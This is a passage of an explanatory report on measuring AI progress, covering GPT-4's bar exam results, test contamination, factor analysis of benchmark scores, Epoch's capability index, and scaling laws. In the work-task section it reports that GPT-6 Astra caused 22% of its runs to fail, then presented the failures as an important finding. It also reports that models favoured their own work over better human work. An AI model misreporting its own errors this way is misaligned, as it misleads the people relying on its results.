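| Candidates who passed | 0 | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The right row to use depends on the question. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez considers first-time candidates the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. OpenAI's claim was about test takers in general, so the July group seems the fairest test of it, and that group puts GPT-4 in the top third rather than the top tenth.

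The discussion so far assumes that the score of 298 is accurate. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times with various settings, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The prompt made some difference, as GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given several worked examples.

The written score is less certain. The original graders were lawyers who hadn't had the official training for bar graders, and they didn't report using the official marking guidelines. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers that Maryland had published without scores. They also knew they were grading a machine, though independent lawyers who later graded samples without knowing this gave the same marks or higher. If the true written score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on the written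 part.

The conclusion that GPT-4 passed is much safer, because its written score would have to be 28 points too high before the total fell below 270. GPT-4 also scored much higher than GPT-3.5 in every row of the table. But passing does not mean that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and lawyers' daily work is not answering multiple-choice questions. Martínez adds that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4's parameters hold much of the information from its training text.

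### Questions that GPT-4 may have seen before

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text, is hard to rule out for a model trained on a large part of the public internet. To check for it, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each test question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and searched for them in GPT-4's training text. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared there. For each exam, OpenAI recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

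The bar exam had no contaminated questions, meaning questions that also appeared in GPT-4's training text. On the LSAT, 39% of the questions were contaminated, but removing them raised GPT-4's score from 163 to 169. Removing the contaminated quarter of HumanEval lowered its score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. Every GRE writing question and 92% of the AP English Literature questions were contaminated, yet GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on either exam. Across the exams, removing contaminated questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

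This check can miss many copies, because a slightly reworded or translated question may share no 50-character stretch with the original. Another way to look for the effects of memorisation is to change the questions and see whether accuracy falls. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested nine language models on 100 GSM8K problems and altered versions of them. Average accuracy was 89.9% on the original problems, 87.6% on paraphrases, and 86.2% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of variants with different names and numbers. Larger changes in meaning lowered accuracy further. Familiar wording may therefore add a few points to a model's score, which is small compared with the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

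Programming contests allow a stricter test, since each problem has a publication date and GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021. Shortly after the release, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) followed this up in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. Such a sharp change within a week is hard to explain by difficulty, which suggests that GPT-4 had memorised many of the older solutions.

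This is not true of all programming. The Microsoft group tested GPT-4 on 100 Leetcode problems that appeared after October 2022, about a year after most of its training data ended. It solved 38% on the first attempt, the same as the average for the site's human users, while a version of GPT-3.5 solved 19%. Interview problems like these tend to be variations on well-known techniques, so a model can solve ones it has not seen, whereas a new contest problem is more likely to require a new idea.

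After these checks, GPT-4 is still clearly better than GPT-3.5 at answering exam questions, solving word problems and writing short programs, and GPT-3.5 is clearly better than GPT-3. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, especially on GSM8K and HumanEval, and the comparison with people is weaker than the headlines suggested. GPT-4 reached the level of a trained person on many written exams, but not in essays or in mathematics and programming contests.

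The best models have since come close to the maximum score on all five benchmarks, so these tests can't measure much further progress. On GSM8K, both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 95% when they wrote out their working. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems contain serious errors, which may explain some of the remaining wrong answers.

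## Whether ability at different tasks rises together

People call GPT-4 a general-purpose model partly because it will attempt almost any text task, as GPT-2 would too. A stronger claim is that a model that beats another at law usually also beats it at arithmetic, translation and programming, so a single number can describe most of the difference between them. Researchers can test this by giving many models many tests and checking whether the scores rise together.

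Psychologists have studied this question in people for about a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis is the standard method for studying this pattern.

### Factor analysis with five invented models

Suppose five models take three tests and get these scores out of 100. The last column is a result of the analysis, not a test score.

| Model | Law | Summaries | Programming | Ability |
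|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 52 | 11 | −2 |
| B | 36 | 54 | 21 | −1 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 46 | 0 |
| D | 64 | 64 | 51 | 1 |
| E | 68 | 72 | 71 | 2 |

The correlation between any two of the tests is between 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship. Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce such correlations, and here one factor is enough. If the models have the abilities in the last column, the law score is roughly 50 + 10 × ability, the summary score 60 + 5 × ability and the programming score 40 + 15 × ability. Every score is within 6 points of its formula.

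The usual measure of how well a factor fits the scores is the share of variance it explains. On the law test, the squared distances of the five scores from their average of 50 add up to 1,040. Their squared distances from the formula's predictions add up to 40, so the factor explains 96% of the variance. A test's loading, usually between 0 and 1, measures how closely scores on that test follow the factor.

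One factor may not be enough to explain real scores. If a history test were added, and the models that beat their predicted law score also beat their predicted history score, the analyst would add a second factor. Principal component analysis is a similar method. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it does not account for measurement error.

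Both methods describe differences between models, so they can't show whether a model uses the same parts of its network for law and programming.

### One factor or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The models ranged from 0.4 to 530 billion parameters and included GPT-3 but not GPT-4. Scores on almost all the tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56. This supports the claim that abilities rise together, but the correlation is far weaker than in the invented table.

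A procedure that weighs accuracy against simplicity favoured three factors, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total before rounding. The analysis produces only numbers, so the researchers named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings:

- Comprehension, which included summarising news articles (loading 0.91) and answering questions about a story (0.86).
- Language modelling, which included predicting the next token in several collections of text (0.88 to 1.00).
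- Reasoning, which included the GSM8K word problems (0.96) and finding patterns in strings of symbols (0.74).

MMLU, which mixes exam subjects, depended on both reasoning (a loading of 0.64) and comprehension (0.45). Some tasks fit the factor names badly. Spotting toxic comments had a loading of 0.83 on reasoning, while questions from the LSAT (the law school admission test) had only 0.46.

The three factors were also correlated. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, and the data were consistent with none. One reason may be instruction tuning, a common form of further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Models trained this way tended to be better at reasoning (0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50).

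The sample was small for this method, with barely more language models than tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard measure of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.9. The language models were also not independent, because 21 of the 29 came from three companies and many were different sizes of the same design. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, and it sorted nearly all the tasks into the same three groups, so the grouping is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

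Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied psychologists' factor models of human ability to language models. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, then used these instead of the model's size to predict its performance on other tasks. These few components explained much of the variance in the scores, and within some model families they rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

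In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) objects that the main factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so any method that looks for what the scores have in common will find size first. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. On results from a public ranking of open models, this model fitted the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto.

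If model size explains the common factor, that is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the factor is a faculty inside the model, like general intelligence in people. It isn't a problem for the more limited claim that abilities rise together as developers build bigger models, because that claim already treats size as the explanation. In the 29-model study, size was only part of the explanation. The logarithm of model size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning, so it accounted for about half of the variance in comprehension and a quarter of the variance in reasoning.

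### How the capability index works

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark, which is rarely true over several years. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models get nearly everything right, and nobody runs the hardest new ones on GPT-2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that can use incomplete data. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for overall ability.

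The method assigns an ability *C* to each model and a difficulty *D* and slope *a* to each benchmark. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\bigl(a(C - D)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.1)) = σ(−1.5), or 18%. GPT-4.5 should score 49% and GPT-5 should score 84%. If the slope were 6, GPT-4 would score 5% and GPT-5 would score 96%. A steep slope means the questions are all about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of ability.

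Benchmarks that no model has taken in common can still go on the same scale if other benchmarks connect them. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 27% | Not tested |
| Model Y | Not tested | 73% | 12% |

According to the formula, a score of 88% puts Model X 2 units above the difficulty of the easy test, and 27% puts it 1 unit below that of the middle test. The middle test is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. Model Y's scores put it 1 unit above the middle test and 2 below the hard test, so the hard test is 3 units harder than the middle one and 6 units harder than the easy one, although neither model took both the easy and hard tests. The formula also predicts that Model Y would get 98% on the easy test and Model X 2% on the hard one. If Model Y had skipped the middle test, the two models would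 have had no test in common, and there would be no way to place the easy and hard tests on the same scale.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

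Only differences between *C* and *D* affect the predictions, so the researchers had to choose a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, the test of choosing which noun fits a sentence, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives no margin of error for these two models, presumably because their scores define the scale.

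For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This is only moderately impressive, because the formula was fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues' comparison of the index with the time horizon is a better test, because the time horizon played no part in the fit. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people need, at which it succeeds half the time. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare accounted for a median of 62%.

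### Objections to a single number

Benchmark scores could share a common factor even if no general ability lies behind it. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. If each company prepares its new models for all of them, the scores will rise together even if the models get no better at anything else. Copies of test questions in the training text would have the same effect.

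This probably accounts for only some of the pattern. Of the 29 models in the 2023 study, 21 had no instruction tuning, and most of them date from before companies competed heavily on these tests, yet the scores were still correlated. The index's success in predicting time horizons is further evidence, though developers also train hard for software tasks. Kearns argues more generally for combining benchmarks, because each has its own faults, such as wrong answer keys or leaked questions, and these partly cancel out. But errors that all the benchmarks share, such as those from training for tests in general, don't cancel out.

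The order of the models on the scale is more certain than the distances between them. On a test with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts an improvement from 50% to 73% and one from 88% to 95% as about 1 unit each. If 2% of the questions had wrong answer keys, the best possible score would be 98%, and a curve that levels off there would count the second improvement as about 1.3 units and the first still as about 1. Any rising curve would put the models in the same order on this test, but the size of the gaps depends on the curve.

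The spacing between the estimated abilities has some independent support. Within families of models that share a training method, the estimates rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though they were made without compute data. A badly stretched scale would probably bend that line. This argument assumes that true ability also rises in a straight line, which nobody can check without another scale.

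The margins of error also depend on choices. In the paper, a model's error bar shows how far its estimated ability can move before the fit gets 5% worse, which is an arbitrary cut-off. Epoch AI's published 90% intervals are 105 to 118 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 121 to 130 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4 is clearly ahead, but the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points if the intervals are taken at face value.

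The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Epoch AI also revises the scores as new data arrive. Lee put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. A lead of a point or two therefore means very little.

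Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its estimated ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same division in 2025 with a principal component analysis of almost the same data. Two components explained most of the variance. The first roughly matched the index, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile typical of Claude models, with strong programming but weak vision and mathematics.

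Newer models still show differences of this kind. Lee also calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored lower in software engineering (164 to 167). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar profile in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on their 206 professional tasks from 11 fields but was weak at software engineering.

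The single number can be defended because these differences are small compared with the progress over several years. GPT-6 Astra scores about 40 points above the original GPT-4, while its mathematics and software scores are only 6 points apart. The index is therefore good for distinguishing models of different generations, but little help in choosing between two leading models for a particular job.

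### Two models with the same index and different results at work

Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers graded the results against a list of requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

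The next round included their successors, which were roughly tied for the highest score on the index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

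A 17-point gap is large for two models with nearly the same index, but it comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, and other tests of professional work rank the models differently. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 in OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113. These results are better evidence that the two models are good at different work than that Fable is better at work in general.

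Large gaps in practical results don't always contradict the index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often models complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fable 5 is less than 5 points above Opus 4.8 on the index, yet it succeeded almost twice as often. This is expected near the bottom of the logistic curve, where a benchmark slightly steeper than the invented one with a slope of 3 would turn a 5-point gap into a doubling. GPT-5.5's lower result is harder to explain, because its index is about a point higher than that of Opus 4.8.

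The failures in the October round suggest that the index may not fully capture judgement. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to follow but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

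Users of the newer models describe a similar problem. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants. Ethan Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, but still well behind them in important parts of many tasks.

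Most benchmarks use exact questions with answers that are easy to grade, so they leave out much of the judgement involved in deciding what needs doing. A model can therefore improve on all of them together without improving as much at that judgement. Epoch AI's own test has the opposite bias, because its researchers remove tasks that models have mastered. They dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

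## How compute, data and better methods lowered the loss

A developer can lower a base model's loss by making the network larger, by training it on more text, or by improving the network's design, the training procedure or the choice of text. Larger networks and more text both require more compute, and they lower the loss so predictably that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. The effect of better methods is harder to measure, but it matters for explaining why the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster in 2026.

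### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute. If a developer divides the compute *C* well between size and text, the loss *L* follows

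$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the last. According to a literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a curve of this simple form get an exponent of about 0.05.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many training tokens. OpenAI broadly followed this advice with GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

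Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in the 2022 paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is that from the limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

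With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(1.75 \times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00$$

The total applies to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so it isn't GPT-3's loss on any OpenAI test. But its terms suggest that GPT-3 was limited more by its amount of training data than by its size. The data term is four times as large as the model term, and even an infinitely large network trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have had a loss of 1.94.

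Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a problem with these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*. They recovered the results of the training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper and repeated the fit. The original formula described those results poorly, and its margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them. The corrected values are *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482.0, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For GPT-3, the two versions compare as follows:

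| Part of GPT-3's loss | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, *E* | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Model term | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.132 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.01 |

With the corrected constants, the total hardly changes and the data term is still the larger one, though now only about twice the model term. The correction also resolves a conflict with Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, guided mainly by two other methods. For GPT-3's compute, the original constants put the lowest loss at about 25 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 90 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants put it at about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter.

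Under the corrected formula, OpenAI's division of compute for GPT-3 was a fairly small mistake. The best division of the same compute would have lowered the loss by only 0.016, and OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. Under the original constants, it would have needed about a third.

DeepMind also tested the recommendation. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's group had erred by not adjusting the learning rate to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) disputed this. It traced the difference between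 the two groups' results to how Kaplan's group had counted the last layer's compute, how long they had warmed up the learning rate, and how they had tuned the training of small models.

Developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller network is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers use up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount. The Chinchilla formula gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but most companies no longer aim for that.

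### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

Engineers can't tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error, because each trial would cost too much. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave predictably from small runs to large ones, and tested them with a forecast. It trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training set. To these results it fitted

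$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

with *b* negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI then read off the value for GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

The constant *c* is the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), from which OpenAI took this form of the law, interprets *c* as the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. Where the next token is equally likely to be any of ten, for example, no model can average a loss below ln 10, or about 2.3. The first term, the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

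OpenAI didn't publish the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits a new curve to the published points, which span a ten-billion-fold range of compute. The fit gives *b* = −0.120 and a floor of 0.92 bits per word, and it accounts for 99.99% of the variation, compared with 96% for a curve without a floor. Because it includes GPT-4's own result, its accuracy doesn't count as a second successful forecast. The fit does show how far OpenAI had to extrapolate. Ten times the compute removes 24% of the loss above the floor, and the step from the largest trial run to GPT-4 removed about two thirds of it.

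This was strong evidence that the law still held at GPT-4's scale, though forecasting was easier because OpenAI kept its method the same throughout. A law fitted to one set of methods can't predict the effect of a new architecture or a better collection of text, and forecasting the loss doesn't by itself show what the model will be able to do.

### How much of GPT-4's improvement came from compute

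Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. The leaked hardware data are consistent with a ratio between about 50 and 100, assuming the chips ran at between 25% and 50% of their theoretical maximum.

The corrected formula can be used to estimate how much the loss falls when compute increases 67-fold, as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-4's compute were divided optimally, the model would have about 460 billion parameters, train on 7.7 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.90, compared with 2.01 for GPT-3. Better division accounts for 0.016 of the 0.109 difference, and additional compute accounts for the rest. These parameter and token counts are not GPT-4's real ones, and the formula describes DeepMind's methods of 2022. But it suggests that the lesson of Chinchilla, to use more text and fewer parameters, contributed much less to the improvement than the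 increase in compute did.

Even the meaning of training compute has become less clear since then. As Epoch AI points out, a company may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods and better text let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate from the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which a parameter or a token becomes more effective each year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

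GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3. At this rate, methods improved by a factor of about 19 in that time, while compute increased 67-fold. The product of the two is about 1,300, so a developer using the methods of 2020 would have needed about that many times GPT-3's compute to match GPT-4's loss. The interval of 5 to 14 months gives a range of 360 to 7,500, so this figure is rough. On the central estimate, the additional compute contributed more than the better methods.

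Ho, Denain and colleagues later estimated, in the 2025 paper behind the capability index, that the compute needed to reach a given score on the index falls about sixfold a year, or by half every four and a half months. Post-training can raise that score without changing the loss, so this estimate is compatible with the earlier, lower one and doesn't measure how fast pretraining improved.

Both estimates assume that an improvement in methods multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues questioned this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to the 2024 estimate, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations contributed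 less than another factor of 10.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. Suppose that two methods do equally well with one unit of compute, but the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−0.15) with the old method and *C*^(−0.18) with the new one. To match the new method at compute *C*, the old one needs *C*^1.2. The new method's advantage in compute grows from nothing at one unit to a factor of 4 at a thousand units and 16 at a million. With gains of this kind included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930.

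GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both transformers, and the researchers found that many other innovations gave about the same benefit at every scale. If one large step before 2020 produced most of the measured progress, the average rate probably overstates what better methods added between the two models.

Patel and Han measured the contribution of training text separately from that of network design and training procedure. They took the best openly published training recipe and the best public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were largely independent,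 so they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. If the compute needed for a given result had halved every eight months, the gain would have been about 500 times.

GPT-3's training run used 31,000 times as much compute as the largest of these, and Patel and Han gave reasons why the balance may change with scale. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully filtered text. A large one can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Many design improvements were also meant to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable or saving memory. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little of that benefit.

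Other small-scale experiments, however, have produced large speed-ups. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a speed-up of 33 times. Some of the speed-up comes from software that uses the chips more fully without reducing the number of operations, and the contestants tune everything for one small target. Still, some of their ideas carry over to much larger runs. Developers have since used one, the Muon method for adjusting parameters, to train large models such as Kimi K2.

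Algorithmic efficiency improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4, probably by a large amount, but no single yearly rate describes the improvement well. A rate measured on small models may be several times too low or too high for a model like GPT-4, depending on which improvements it covers.

### OpenAI's own loss series

For more than three years after GPT-4, outsiders had little direct evidence of how these changes affected the loss of the leading models. In Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, plus one unreleased model, on code from its own codebase. The test text is a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026). Pachocki linked certain levels of loss to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

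| Loss | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.913 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.761 | GPT-6.2 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further major ones |

GPT-4's loss is only 0.073 per token lower than GPT-3.5's, but over 100 tokens the difference adds up to 7.3. GPT-4 therefore typically gives the true sequence of 100 tokens a probability about 1,500 (*e*^7.3) times as high as GPT-3.5 does. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 is 0.152 per token, which makes the true sequence about 4 million times as probable under GPT-6.2.

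The series starts with GPT-3.5, so it doesn't cover the whole jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Pachocki left out the earlier models because, given the text they were trained on, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

It is also unknown how close the latest models are to the floor, the lowest possible loss. A fall from 0.761 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor on this code were 0.6, but 13% if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects progress in the loss to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger improvement in ability.

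OpenAI published the figures to support Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based on the loss and other measurements, which no company would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The concern is that AI may soon speed up research on pretraining itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

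### The flat years from 2023 to 2025

The loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists about 0.904 for GPT-4o and the first reasoning model, o1, and 0.902 for o1's successor, o3. GPT-4.5 was the exception, at 0.876. By the estimates given earlier, it used 3 to 19 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.037 lower, about half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

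thezvi concluded that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5. This fits the figures, but a flat loss doesn't mean that pretraining methods stood still. OpenAI sold GPT-4o at a much lower price than GPT-4, so the company may have used its gains in efficiency to reach the same loss with a cheaper network. The chart shows only the loss of each model, and without the compute behind it nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much more efficient pretraining became.

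### The steep fall in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the series within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

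Under standard scaling laws, the loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate. In the corrected formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so each increase removes less than the one before. To keep the loss falling at a constant rate, let alone a rising one, a developer has to keep raising the growth rate of compute or find better methods.

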